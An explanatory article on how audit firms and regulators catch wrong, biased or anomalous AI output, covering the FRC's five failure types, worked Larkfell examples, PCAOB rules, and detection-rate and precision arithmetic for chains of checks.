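# Catching wrong, biased and anomalous AI output in audit work

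## AI in audit work and the ways its output goes wrong

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's records that produces an opinion or a set of findings that other people rely on. Auditors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, extract figures, choose transactions to test and draft conclusions. Some of that output is off-norm, meaning wrong, biased or outside the range expected for the task. Firms try to catch it by testing tools before release, running automated checks on each output, passing doubtful cases to a person, having people review the results and monitoring the tools in use. Evidence on how often these checks succeed is uneven and comes from benchmarks, experiments, inspections and a few public failures.

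External auditors come from an independent firm and report on a company's published accounts. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, public-sector auditors examine government bodies, and tax authorities choose which taxpayers to audit. Most of the vocabulary comes from external audit.

### What an auditor is looking for

Larkfell Furniture, an invented company, makes desks. In the year to 30 June 2026 it had sales of £8 million and a profit of £600,000. Its directors prepare the financial statements, but the bank that lends to it and the shareholders who do not work there cannot easily verify them. An audit exists to raise such readers' confidence in the statements, according to *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the UK. The auditor does this by giving an opinion on whether the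 statements follow the accounting rules in all material respects.

Suppose Larkfell delivered £45,000 of desks to a hotel on 6 July but recorded the sale in June. Under the accounting rules, the sale belongs to the following financial year, so the accounts overstate revenue by £45,000. This is a misstatement, a term that covers both fraud and honest error, and missing or misleading notes as well as wrong figures.

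Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change a reader's decision. Say the auditor sets it at £30,000 for Larkfell, which is 5% of profit. The hotel sale is then material. A £200 error in the stationery account is not, unless many such errors add up or the £200 turns out to be a hidden payment to a director. The FRC requires auditors to consider the nature of a misstatement as well as its size.

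To find out when the desks left, the auditor needs audit evidence, which is the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion. Larkfell's sales ledger and the haulier's signed delivery note are both evidence. The note is stronger evidence here, because whoever recorded the sale early may also control the ledger.

If the finance director explains that the desks went out on 30 June and the paperwork followed late, the auditor should still ask for the note. This questioning attitude is called professional scepticism. The US standard, *AS 1000* (2024) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is more specific. Auditors must not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive, must not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest, and must consider their own possible bias as well as management's. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's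 output without enough scrutiny, which matters a good deal once software does part of the work.

An auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of assurance, and accepts some risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. A faulty AI output matters to the audit when it raises that risk.

### What auditors use AI for

Alkan, in *Audit's not so secret agents*, describes sampling as the compromise that audits have always relied on. Auditors can't check everything, so they test some items and judge the rest from those. Software can go through every journal entry (the line in the ledger that records a transaction or an adjustment) and score how unusual each one looks. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms along with Deloitte, EY and PwC, had this kind of scoring for some years before it added a chatbot and then agents to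 its audit platform (KPMG, 2025).

Other tools compare the ledger with the paperwork behind it. In CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025), PwC describes using one called Evidence Match for payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, which covers nearly every area where its auditors test figures directly. Auditors then spend their time on the differences.

Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text from patterns learned in training, extended automation to documents. In 2024, KPMG was already offering its teams AI help in reviewing meeting minutes for accounting and fraud risks, according to a company release quoted in Going Concern's *Maybe AI will help KPMG finally get gud at auditing*. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool for the same job. The tool splits the year's board minutes into numbered passages and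 summarises each meeting. It then reviews all the minutes together for themes that emerge only across several meetings, and merges the results into one summary that cites the passages.

The FRC's guidance also describes a tool in which an LLM extracts the contract terms that affect when a company may record revenue. Some terms are signs of risk whenever they appear, such as a refund clause or a contract length above a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. A separate component uses these signs to score each contract, and the contracts above a threshold form the sample the auditor tests.

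AI also produces first drafts of working papers, the auditor's written record of each test and its result. *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026) reported that KPMG's new platform automates initial documentation and lets teams analyse full populations of transactions. KPMG plans to use it in all its US private company audits from 2027.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and may choose some of those steps itself. In April 2026 EY (2026) announced that it was building agents into EY Canvas, the platform on which 130,000 staff carry out 160,000 audits. The platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal data a year. EY expects the agents to support every audit activity by 2028. Alkan reported that, as of August, the agents could help to assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources.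 EY planned to add agents later in the year that would gather evidence and prepare working papers.

Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, described a trial in which more than 100 agents worked on every phase of the audit of a mid-sized listed company, alongside a conventional audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that in several cases the AI went much deeper and asked better questions, though her firm built the system. An auditor had to step in after an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. This single reported failure gives no error rate, but it shows how an agent can make a mistake in the middle of a long process that a person then has to correct. KPMG intends to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger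 audits before it considers wider use.

### Five ways a language model's output fails

The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories. The output may be deficient, the auditor may misuse sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow a procedure that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions.

For deficient output from an LLM, the FRC lists five kinds. The examples below come from the invented audit of Larkfell.

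| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model has made the information up | A summary of the minutes reports a board vote in March to borrow £200,000. The minutes contain no such vote. |
| Omission | Something that belongs in the output is missing | A summary of the hotel's contract leaves out a clause that lets the hotel return the desks for a refund within 90 days. |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | The minutes record serious concern that the largest customer will leave. In the summary, the board "reviewed customer relationships". |
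| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion does not follow from the support offered | A draft working paper treats a £60,000 debt as safe because the customer paid last year, although the file holds a notice of that customer's insolvency. |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or contradicts an earlier output without justification | A working paper gives stock as £1.2 million in a table and £1.02 million in the text. |

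According to the FRC, these failures occur because LLMs reproduce patterns in language without true understanding, are limited to the information in their training data, and can store only so many patterns. Their context window also limits how much text they can take into account at once, so details from a long document can be lost.

The faults in the table differ greatly in what a reviewer needs to notice them. The two stock figures contradict each other within the working paper. A reviewer can catch the invented vote by checking the cited minutes, which don't record it. The missing refund clause is harder to notice because nothing in the summary of the hotel's contract shows that it exists, so the reviewer has to read the contract itself. Ahmed, an audit manager at the firm Armstrong Watson, says that in audit, what is missing can matter as much as what is there. He worries less about AI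 replacing auditors overnight than about auditors who gradually stop challenging output that looks credible.

Some deficient output is caused by the material or instructions given to the model. Software that converts scans into text can misread a digit, and an auditor may upload last year's memo as background when parts of it are no longer true. The FRC gives two examples of instructions that cause problems. If an auditor asks only for a summary of a complex document, the tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, including the one part that matters to the audit. If an auditor tells the tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and add up the results, without telling it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, the overall assessment may be too favourable.

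### How small errors grow along a chain

Most audit tools combine several components, and the FRC uses the term "combination risk" for faults that arise between components or through repeated use of the same one. One such fault is amplification, in which a small error in one component grows in the next. Suppose one component labels a single £900 repair bill at Larkfell as an equipment purchase, which is a trivial error on its own. The next component uses that label to classify the supplier, and all 60 of the supplier's £900 bills move out of the year's costs and into assets. The error is now £54,000, well above materiality.

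Information can also be lost gradually, even when each component summarises its input acceptably. The minutes might record that the bank may demand its loan back if sales fall below £7 million. The summary of that meeting might mention only "conditions on the bank loan", and the summary of the year might say only that "the board discussed financing". By then the auditor has lost a fact that bears on whether Larkfell can survive.

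Output can also go wrong when components miscommunicate. The haulier's note dates the hotel delivery 06/07/2026, which in Britain means 6 July. A component that expects the month first reads it as 7 June, so the sale appears to fall in the right year and the £45,000 misstatement goes undetected.

Agent systems add a component that coordinates the other agents. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that KPMG would pilot "orchestration agents", which choose the agents suited to a task and launch the steps that follow. An error in orchestration carries into all of those steps. The FRC describes one way this can happen. The system repeatedly compresses the original instruction to save space in the context window, and the meaning shifts slightly each time, so later steps serve a goal that the auditor never set.

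### When the output is sound and the reading is not

A correct output can still mislead an auditor. In the FRC's example, a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a complete summary of the contracts, does no further work on them, and so misses signs of other obligations for which the company may need to set money aside in its accounts. In another case, the auditor treats the output of a risk assessment tool as the conclusion, when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement.

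The methodology itself may be at fault. A tool that scores all of Larkfell's sales covers far more of them than an auditor who traces 30 to delivery notes, but it may establish much less about any one sale. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically. It does not require the new procedure to be exactly as persuasive as the old one, provided that the firm does not overstate what the scores prove and the audit as a whole still meets the standards. The FRC's mitigations and the auditing standards address how firms should guard against all these risks.

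### Wrong output, biased output and odd data

People in this field use the word "anomaly" loosely, for either a fault in the tool or an unusual fact about the client. Suppose the journal-scoring tool flags an entry as posted by Larkfell's finance director at 11 p.m. on the last day of the year. (A flag is a signal that an item needs a closer look.) If the director did post it then, the output is correct and the anomaly is in Larkfell's books. The auditor still has to investigate, because the entry may be fraudulent or the director may simply have been working late to close the year.

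If a warehouse clerk had posted the entry at noon, the output would simply be wrong, and a quick check of the ledger would show the error.

Bias is harder to see. If the tool's training data contained few entries with Polish descriptions, it might give higher risk scores to entries from Larkfell's Polish workshop. A reviewer who checks the scores one by one could find each of them reasonable and miss the bias, which shows up only when someone compares many scores across the two sites and allows for real differences in risk between them. The stakes are higher when the tool scores people, for example to select taxpayers for audit.

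An automated check cannot always distinguish a faulty tool from an unusual client. Suppose a tool reports a gross margin of 71% for Larkfell, a furniture maker that might be expected to earn about half that. A rule that flags implausible figures will rightly catch this one, but someone has to check the source to find out whether the software misread a number or Larkfell inflated its sales. An auditor who assumes the tool is wrong and "corrects" the figure may erase the most important finding of the audit.

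### Counting what a check catches

Any check that either flags an item or passes it has four possible results. Suppose a tool extracts 1,000 figures from Larkfell's documents, 40 of them wrongly, and an automated check flags 90 for human review.

| | The check flags it | The check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure is wrong | 30 (caught errors) | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Figure is correct | 60 (false alarms) | 900 (correct passes) | 960 |
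| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the check catches, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and medical researchers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here 30 out of 90, or 33%. A low detection rate leaves errors in the audit file. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and reviewers may also come to assume that most flags are false alarms.

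Overall accuracy, which vendors might prefer to quote, is a poor guide here. The check handles 930 of the 1,000 figures correctly (93%), but a check that never flagged anything would get 96% right.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the tool improves so that only 4 figures in 1,000 are wrong, the same check will catch about 3 of them and still raise about 62 false alarms, so precision falls to roughly 5%. For a check that uses a score, moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. In the FRC's contract tool, a lower threshold selects more contracts, so it finds more of the risky ones but also gives the auditor more harmless ones to test.

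The table depends on first deciding what counts as wrong. Flagging the late-night journal entry is correct if the tool is meant to find unusual entries, but a false alarm if it is meant to find misstatements and the entry turns out to be legitimate. Two studies of the same tool could report very different precision for this reason alone. The table also gives every error the same weight, so a missed £40 counts as much as the hotel's £45,000.

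In a live audit, nobody can fill in the whole table. Reviewers check the 90 flagged figures and learn which were wrong, which gives them the precision, but the 10 misses are among the 910 figures that nobody has rechecked. To estimate the detection rate, someone must either recheck a sample of the passed figures or plant known errors in the material beforehand, called seeded errors, and count how many the check finds. Results from seeded errors apply to real work only as far as those errors resemble the ones the tool makes on its own.

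## What regulators and auditing standards require

Rules and guidance set out how checks on AI output should work, but they are not evidence that the checks are effective. The most detailed so far, the FRC's guidance of March 2026, gives no detection rates and sets no limit on how many errors a tool may make. The FRC says in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that this is the first such guidance from any audit regulator, and that it codifies good practice rather than responding to quality problems the FRC had identified.

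The human auditor is always accountable, and the guidance doesn't change that. Firms still have reason to follow it, because the FRC calls it a foundation for its future work on AI. In *AI-related risks in audit*, published by the international accountancy body ACCA, the lawyers Julie Matheson and Ian Ko also advise firms to treat alignment with the guidance as a compliance priority.

### Four groups of safeguards

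The FRC wrote its guidance for the central teams that develop a firm's AI tools and the methods for using them. It groups the safeguards against deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

A tool that splits a long job into steps can use more computing power on the whole job, and a person or another component can check the work between steps. Fixed rules can reject an output that cites no source, falls outside a plausible range or contains figures that disagree. The Larkfell working paper, with its two different stock figures, would fail the last of these rules. An LLM can use a calculator for arithmetic. A second LLM can review the first one's work and accept it, reject it or escalate it to a person. The FRC thinks even the same model can meaningfully review its own output if the second prompt sets different priorities,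 but it cites no test of this.

Certification is the firm's own process for testing and approving a tool for a stated use, so approval to summarise minutes doesn't extend to reviewing contracts. The firm looks at the tool's inputs, how it works and its outputs. It usually can't see an LLM's training data, and vendors may not disclose how their components work, so the FRC expects output tests to carry more weight than they would for other software. The tests may use ordinary cases, unusual cases and a deliberately varied set, and may target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Many will be qualitative, and the FRC suggests structured criteria to help graders be consistent. The firm decides how many errors to tolerate and how serious they can be.

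A firm may release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it. Those teams often also carry out the full conventional procedure, as KPMG's auditors did in the trial on a FTSE 250 company.

Staff education covers when to use a tool, how to instruct it and which faults to expect. Governance means policies, such as restricting auditors to prompts that specialists have written and tested. The FRC's reasons for tight control include high stakes, results that change with the wording of the prompt, pilot teams that misuse the tool, and reviewers who may not reliably spot its errors.

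A person reviewing AI output needs to be competent to notice the likely errors. They check that the output is complete, accurate, consistent and in line with what they know of the company. The reviewer may need to form an independent view first. For example, an auditor might draw up their own list of risks and then compare it with the AI's. With agents, people also oversee the work while it is under way, at control points where the system stops for a person's review or approval. The designers might place a control point after an important intermediate result, before a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time.

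### When more testing justifies less review

Firms don't have to apply every safeguard in full. The FRC accepts lighter review if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. Review may have to be heavier when auditors write their own prompts, because the central team can't test every prompt they might write.

The confidence a firm needs also depends on what the auditor will do with the output. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of wrong output if the procedure still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives. For example, a tool that reads all 400 of Larkfell's sales contracts and misses a few risky clauses could still leave less audit risk than an auditor who reads 20 contracts perfectly.

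This flexibility creates a risk that the FRC doesn't spell out. Firms learn about a tool's errors partly through review. If good test results lead to lighter review, and the tool then does worse on real clients than in testing, fewer people are in a position to notice. The firm needs another way to find errors, such as regularly rechecking a sample of outputs that nobody questioned. The FRC recommends monitoring the quality and consistency of output, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour, but leaves the method open.

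Monitoring can also prompt a firm to certify a tool again. The FRC lists five possible reasons for doing so:

- an update to a component or an input has materially changed the tool's performance
- the firm wants to use the tool for something materially different
- someone has observed performance problems
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies have changed in a relevant way
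- a certain amount of time has passed

The FRC says that a firm "may choose" to recertify for these reasons, and it sets no interval. The first reason is hard to apply because vendors update their models periodically, and a firm can't tell whether an update has materially changed a tool's performance without repeating at least some of the original tests. A firm can do this after every update if it keeps a fixed set of test documents with known answers, but will find it harder to compare results if it relied on qualitative impressions the first time.

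### The board-minutes summariser

The FRC's two worked examples describe a hypothetical firm, and the firm combines its safeguards very differently in each.

The first example is a tool that summarises a year of board minutes and cites the passages it used. The prompts require the model to include a matter if its relevance is in doubt and to add nothing that isn't in the minutes. Auditors must use these prompts, and anyone who wants to change one can consult a central technical team. Before approving the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors.

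The auditor then reads the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. Where the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the company or affects the risk assessment, the auditor examines the cited passages more closely.

Suppose the model makes some of the Larkfell errors with no sign of doubt. Either the citation or the full reading should expose the invented board vote. But when the summary plays down the board's concern about losing its largest customer, the citation points to the right passage, so an auditor who only confirms that the passage exists will miss the error. The auditor has to read the passage and compare its tone with the summary's.

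If the summary leaves out the bank's right to demand its loan back, the auditor has no citation to follow and can catch the omission only by reading the full document.

A lot therefore depends on how carefully the auditor reads. The FRC doesn't specify whether the auditor should read the minutes before or after the summary. The tool is meant to let auditors concentrate on the most relevant parts, so they will probably read the rest faster, and that is where a fact missing from the summary is likely to be.

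The firm considered a more complex system that might have made the reading unnecessary. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that having auditors read the minutes would give the same confidence more efficiently. It also accepts more errors when certifying the tool than it would if nobody read the minutes, so the two safeguards depend on each other. If busy teams start to skim, the firm will be using a tool it approved on the assumption that someone would check its output properly.

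### The contract-review tool

The second example, the tool that scores contracts to select the auditor's sample, gets far less human checking. By default, nobody reviews its classification of each contract.

People are involved at three other points. The model escalates to the auditor when it is too uncertain about whether to extract a term or how to evaluate it. The auditor considers whether the output as a whole fits what they know of the company. While testing the selected contracts, the auditor also watches for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected.

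The firm decides how good the tool has to be by considering how much assurance it needs about revenue, how much its other procedures will provide, and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. Specialists set the weight of each risk indicator and the threshold for selecting a contract. The certification team then tests real and hypothetical combinations of indicators to see whether the right contracts would be selected. The firm can set a lower threshold if it has less trust in the tool's reading of contracts.

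Because nobody corrects individual classifications, the FRC regards the tool's performance in testing as a "good proxy" for its performance in use. This is reasonable as long as the test contracts resemble the client's. A firm that tested the tool mostly on standard supply agreements would know much less about how it handles a bespoke contract with a hotel.

A confident error in this tool can make a contract's score too high or too low. If the model detects a refund clause that doesn't exist, the score rises and the contract may enter the sample. The auditor can see which indicators raised the score, looks for the clause and doesn't find it, so the error wastes a little time but does little harm.

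A missed clause is more serious. Suppose the contract for Larkfell's hotel sale never uses the word "refund" but lets the buyer return desks within 90 days "for full credit". The model extracts nothing and flags no uncertainty. The score stays below the threshold, so the contract is left out of the sample and nobody reads it.

Several things could still reveal the problem. The auditor might know that hotels usually negotiate a right of return and wonder why no hotel contract was selected. Another contract with the same wording might be in the sample for a different reason. A test of credit notes issued after the year end might find the returned desks. But none of these directs anyone to this contract. A lower threshold would help only if the contract had scored points for other terms.

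Escalation does not help here, because it depends on the model flagging its own uncertainty. In the contract example, the firm relies on the model to do this, although in the minutes example the firm warns its staff that the same kind of model tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong. The certification team does test whether the model escalates some intentionally ambiguous cases, but those are cases that people find ambiguous, and a person would understand the hotel's clause at once. The general accuracy tests would show roughly how often the model misses a clause like this, but not in which of a client's contracts.

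The auditor could also read a few contracts drawn at random from below the threshold. A person would then see some of the tool's misses, and over many audits the firm could estimate how common they are. The FRC doesn't include this among the example's safeguards, but it does identify the risk that the firm may overestimate how well the tool finds risky contracts, and so how much assurance it provides. Its safeguards against this are certification and close work with audit and accounting specialists.

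### What US auditors must do with flagged items

Binding rules give less detail about tools than about what happens after an item is flagged. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover "technology-assisted analysis" (analysing electronic information with software). They apply to PCAOB audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first accounts affected at a calendar-year company are those for 2026.

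The PCAOB states that the amendments do not specifically address AI or how a firm should evaluate its tools. But the new paragraph on flagged items applies to every "test of details", however the auditor chose the items. This kind of test checks the items that make up an account, for example the date, amount or terms of a sale. The paragraph therefore applies when an AI tool flags sales during such a test.

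The auditor's investigation should determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. "Should" creates a duty in PCAOB standards, and an auditor who does something else has to show that the alternative achieved the standard's objectives. The PCAOB doesn't prescribe how to investigate or how many items to examine, because it considers the possible situations too varied.

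Auditors can sometimes deal with flagged items as a group. In the PCAOB's example, a tool finds many payments that differ from the invoices, and the auditor discovers that exchange rates explain the differences, that the contracts allow for this and that the company has accounted for it correctly. The auditor may then be able to treat those payments as a group. Grouping may be inappropriate if the items are unrelated. A manager's explanation is not enough, because under existing standards asking questions does not alone provide sufficient evidence.

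The auditor investigates to find faults in the company. Suppose a tool flags 60 sales and the auditor finds that it misread the dates on 55 of them. Those 55 are neither misstatements nor signs of weak controls, so the paragraph doesn't require any further action on them, such as finding out why the tool failed or telling the people who maintain it. Any duty to do so would have to come from the rules on quality control.

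The amendments also cover items the tool did not select. When auditors pick specific items to test, they should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, they should perform further procedures to address that risk. US rules don't govern the FRC's example, but under this requirement an auditor using the contract tool would have to consider every contract below the threshold, including the hotel's. Relying on the low scores, though convenient, would be circular if the tool had scored the hotel's contract low because it missed the clause, so the auditor would need another reason to consider those contracts safe.

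Commenters asked the PCAOB what an auditor should conclude when a tool checks a whole population and flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer, but said that an auditor who matches all quantities invoiced to all quantities shipped may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

Such documents often reach the auditor through the company, in electronic form. Under another new paragraph, the auditor should understand where the company got this information and how it processed it, and should test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls over it work. This matters for AI because a tool can read an altered delivery note correctly and still give the wrong answer. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral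 of the Effective Date* (2025) that the paragraph was not clear enough to implement successfully, and asked for a delay. Two months later the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement to help auditors apply the paragraph, but kept the December effective date for the amendments.

### Who answers for the tool

Quality management standards, which govern the firm as a whole, cover responsibility for a tool's reliability. In the UK, ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards, and the FRC presents certification as one way firms respond to that duty. Matheson and Ko add that under this standard and ISA (UK) 220, which covers quality in a single audit, the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible regardless of a vendor's assurances.

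The American counterpart, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than first planned. Under the standard, a firm should have policies to make its technology reliable and secure enough for its audits, and staff should understand the technology they use to obtain and evaluate evidence. If a tool comes from a vendor or the firm's international network, the firm should understand how the supplier develops and maintains it, and supplement or adapt it as necessary. The standard does not set an error rate above which a tool is considered unreliable.

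In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments to QC 1000, subject to approval by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under one amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit would have to look for similar deficiencies in other audits only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This saves effort when the mistake is an individual auditor's. But a faulty tool may repeat its error in every audit that uses it, and a fault that is trivial for one client can be material for another. Firms would therefore do well to read "could" broadly when software is the cause.

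International standards are also changing, though slowly. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards form the basis of the UK's, proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. IAASB (2026) presented the revisions as support for rapid digital innovation. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence to suit the digital environment. Comments are open until 15 December, and the IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026). It plans to publish only non-binding material on technology and quality management.

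Internal auditors work under the Global Internal Audit Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, in force since January 2025. The head of internal audit must regularly evaluate the department's technology, train staff to use new tools and make sure someone supervises each engagement. Findings must rest on relevant, reliable and sufficient information, whether a person or a tool gathered it. These general duties include no specific test for AI output.

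The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, published a practice aid in October 2026 on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a warning that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism.

In June, the CCAB, the joint committee of the UK and Irish accountancy bodies, opened a consultation on a draft statement about the ethical use of AI. According to Matheson and Ko's summary in ACCA's article, the draft holds accountants personally responsible for their work when they use AI. It describes threats to their ethics, such as the temptation to rely on a tool to cut costs at the expense of quality, and advises them to validate all inputs and outputs. This advice may conflict with the FRC's contract tool, where the firm validates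 the tool in advance and nobody validates each classification. Such a tool would not meet the final statement if a person must check every output. But if testing the tool counts as validation, the advice adds little to what the FRC has already written.

### Criticism of the guidance, and the case for judgement

Practitioners have broadly welcomed the FRC's guidance, with some reservations. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (ICAEW, 2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the English and Welsh accountancy institute's technology faculty board, objects that the guidance buries automation bias in a single paragraph while giving far more detail on process and compliance. He also worries about what will happen to professional judgement in the long term.

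Clark's count is a little unfair, since the FRC also mentions automation bias in its pages on review, oversight and the minutes example, though only briefly. The FRC tells firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any. The closest it comes is advising reviewers to form an independent view to compare with the output, which it presents as general good practice for reviews.

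Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI in audit arrives as a new feature in a product that the firm already uses. The firm then has little control over the design and may not know which questions to ask. His colleague Ian Pay said that smaller firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the FRC assumes they have. In the contract example, these specialists write the prompts, weigh the indicators, set the threshold and run the tests. Without them, a small firm would have to depend much more on human review or trust someone else's certification.

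Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, said some readers found it dense. He also gave one of the better arguments for its flexibility, which is that a firm can never guarantee that a tool will always produce exactly the right output, because there are too many possible inputs and generative AI is probabilistic. For the same reason, a regulator could not write a fixed set of tests that covers every combination of tool, client and document.

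The other main argument is that detailed rules go out of date. The PCAOB adopted its amendments in June 2024, and they first apply to financial years that began 18 months later, by which time firms were moving from analytics to agents. Because the PCAOB wrote them as principles, they can still apply to tools it didn't have in mind. Most commenters supported that approach, although many also asked for examples and clearer boundaries.

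Those requests point to the weakness of relying on judgement. PCAOB research found that some auditors avoided technology-assisted analysis because they were unsure what the regulator would accept, and the dispute over electronic documents from outside the company shows that a broad principle can leave even large firms uncertain. Pressure for more specific rules continues, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that auditors, investors and lawmakers urged the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026), the PCAOB planned a research project this year on what action the growing use of technology-based tools might require.

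Relying on firms' judgement also makes it hard for an outsider to tell a careful firm from a careless one. Two firms could test the same contract tool, tolerate very different numbers of missed clauses and both say they have appropriate confidence in it. A regulator could let firms choose their own safeguards and still ask them to record how many seeded errors those safeguards caught. Neither the FRC in its guidance nor the PCAOB in its amendments asks for that figure.

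## The arithmetic of a chain of checks

If a firm knew what share of errors each of its checks caught, it could estimate how many wrong figures still reach the audit file. The calculation is short, but its assumptions often don't hold for real tools and reviewers.

### Two reviewers, 92 errors or 157

In an invented example, an AI tool extracts 10,000 figures from clients' documents and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. An automated check catches 70% of the wrong figures and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 140 wrong figures and 490 correct ones, 630 in all, and misses the other 60 errors.

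A reviewer then checks the 630 flags. In experiments, human reviewers have had detection rates as far apart as 77% and 31%, so the result depends considerably on which rate is used.

| | Reviewer catches 77% | Reviewer catches 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the automated check missed | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged errors the reviewer missed | 32 | 97 |
| Errors left | 92 | 157 |
| Share of the original 200 caught | 54% | 22% |

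Even a perfect reviewer would leave 60 errors undetected, because nobody looks at the 9,370 figures that the automated check didn't flag. In this design the two detection rates multiply (70% × 77% = 54%), so the check and the reviewer together can never catch more errors than the check alone. The reviewer's job is to separate real errors from false alarms, and each real error they dismiss reduces the number caught.

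If the reviewer read all 10,000 figures instead, the miss rates would multiply. The automated check misses 30% of the errors and the reviewer would miss 23% of those, leaving 6.9%, or about 14 errors, undetected. This assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert while reading 16 times as many figures, and that the reviewer and the automated check miss errors independently.

The table also assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct figure to a wrong one. A reviewer who did so in 2% of the 490 false alarms would add about 10 new errors.

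### Why most flags are false alarms

Only 140 of the 630 flags are real, so precision is 22%, even though the check is right about 95% of correct figures. The reason is that correct figures outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If p is the share of figures that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Forgetting p is the base-rate fallacy. In an example from a University of Texas at Austin computer security lecture, 1% of network traffic is an attack, and a detector is right 90% of the time about both attacks and normal traffic. About 92% of its alarms are false.

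The same effect can make precision much higher in a test than in live work. Suppose a vendor tests the automated check on a set in which half the figures are wrong. Precision is then 93%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates that give 22% in the running example. A firm that seeds a test with many errors to save time should therefore use the results to estimate the detection rate, not precision.

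Precision falls as a tool makes fewer errors, as it did in the Larkfell example. With 20 errors here instead of 200, a reviewer would have to check about 37 flags for each real error. The calculation also assumes that they examine the last flag as carefully as the first.

Material errors are rarer still. Suppose one figure in 10,000 is materially wrong and the check catches 70% of such errors. For half its flags to be real, it can wrongly flag no more than 7 in every 100,000 correct figures. Axelsson (1999) estimated, on assumptions he considered reasonable, that systems for detecting computer intrusions needed a similarly low false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable. The false-alarm rate limited the usefulness of these systems more than the detection rate did.

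### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the firm adds a second automated check that also reads all 10,000 figures and misses 30% of the errors. If the misses are independent, 9% of the errors (30% × 30%), or 18 out of 200, get past both checks. If both checks miss the same errors, 60 get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

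p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This share cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. If both miss rates are 30%, it is 9% + 21% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Share both checks miss | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 18 |
| 0.26 | 14.5% | 29 |
| 0.36 | 16.6% | 33 |
| 1 | 30% | 60 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations. They had pairs of language models, drawn from a set of 15, judge the same true and false claims from five general datasets, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

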